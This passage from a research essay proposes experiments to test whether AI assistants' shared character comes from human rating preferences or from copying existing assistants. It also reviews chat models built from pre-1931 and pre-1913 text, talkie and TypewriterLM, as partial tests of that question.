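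| | No ratings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **No assistant examples** | SFT on answers written by people | The same SFT, then RLHF |
| **Existing-assistant examples** | SFT on answers from current assistants | The same SFT, then RLHF |

In a test to separate selection from copying, the people who write the SFT answers should use a balanced mix of styles, writing as jokers and brisk experts as often as patient tutors. Otherwise, SFT could teach the model the researchers' idea of a good assistant. The raters should have little experience of AI and should judge only which response is more helpful and less harmful. Telling them to imagine a customer assistant would reintroduce copying from the researchers' instructions.

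The reward model should be built from the same old base model. Reward models inherit differences from their base models, so one built from a modern base model could bring in preferences from recent text. Researchers would also need at least two base models trained on different text, with a separate group of raters for each. With only one base model and one group of raters, they could find that ratings produce an orderly assistant, but not whether separate developers would get the same one.

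They could then compare each version's trait ranking with those of current assistants, using several judges, and repeat the one-word census.

| Result | What it would refute |
|---|---|
| The usual character appears without ratings or assistant examples | The claims that ratings or copying are necessary |
| It appears with ratings alone, but not without them | The claim that data copying is necessary, and the claim that base models already favour the character strongly enough |
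| Ratings alone produce settled characters that differ between groups | The strong form of the selection explanation |
| It appears with assistant examples, but not with ratings alone | The strong form of the selection explanation, and the claim that pretraining is enough |

A further version of the experiment, in which raters follow a large developer's guidelines, would test for recipe copying. If ratings produced the usual character only when raters used those guidelines, the developer's description of an assistant would be causing an effect that the selection explanation attributes to raters' tastes.

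The results could also show how much each cause contributes. Suppose a model's trait ranking correlates with those of current assistants at 0.30 with neither ratings nor assistant examples, 0.40 with ratings alone, 0.65 with examples alone and 0.75 with both. Ratings would add 0.10 and examples 0.35, which would refute the strong form of the selection explanation but fit the weak form. A large effect of assistant examples wouldn't be surprising, given how few it took to pass some of Claude's working habits to a Qwen model.

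Text from before late 2022 still includes science fiction about helpful robots and some early descriptions of AI assistants, so if the usual character appeared without ratings, researchers would want to repeat the experiment with much older text.

### Models built from old books

Several groups have already built chat models from historical text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. They first fine-tuned it on requests and responses taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used DPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging the responses, and finally fine-tuned the model on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

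During DPO, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles". So a model that had learned almost entirely from text written before television picked up a well-known habit of modern assistants while training on a modern judge's preferences.

This example shows reward changing a model's manner, but it isn't evidence for selection over copying. The judge was itself an assistant, so it may have rewarded answers that sounded like an assistant's. People with no experience of AI might have rewarded lists too, or preferred the style of a letter-writing manual. Levine and colleagues mention the habit only in passing and give no measurements. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie less true to its period.

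TypewriterLM comes closer to the version with neither ratings nor assistant examples. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained its base model on text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). For SFT, they allowed responses to use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Fifteen of the training conversations use speeches from Victorian parliamentary debates as the assistant's replies. They did not use DPO or reinforcement learning.

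Modern models still had some influence. Claude Opus wrote the requests for the first 1,000 examples, and a language model helped choose which responses to keep. The restriction on vocabulary also doesn't prevent answers from being organised in a modern way.

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's abilities and its knowledge of events after 1913, but not its character. They also compared it with GPT-1900, another historical model, which was trained on responses that modern models wrote freely. GPT-4o mini chose the better of two TypewriterLM versions over GPT-1900 in 46.5 per cent of comparisons. A model can therefore learn to answer requests reasonably well without imitating a modern assistant's wording, so the decisive experiment looks feasible.

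Both historical models contain a little information about events after their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM, for example, was trained on text about the 1964 Civil Rights Act because its developers' records dated some journals by their first issue. This matters less here than it would in a study of whether a model could predict the future, because a model can't learn how ChatGPT talks from an old journal volume about civil rights.

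Historical text lacks modern help pages as well as assistant transcripts, so if a model trained on text up to 1913 didn't become an orderly assistant, either absence might be the reason. *talkie 13b*, talkie-lm's public list of models, includes a base model trained on modern text with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. Researchers could partly address the problem by giving both models identical post-training and comparing their characters. A third model, trained on web text from before late 2022, would show whether any difference came from assistants or from everything else that changed after 1930.

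The easiest next step would be to give the existing models the trait test and the one-word census. If TypewriterLM turned out to be as methodical and cautious as current assistants, data copying would look much less necessary to explain the persona. Levine and colleagues hope to replace Claude as the judge with one built from their own historical models. If talkie still learned to speak in lists with that judge, a modern assistant's preferences could not explain it.
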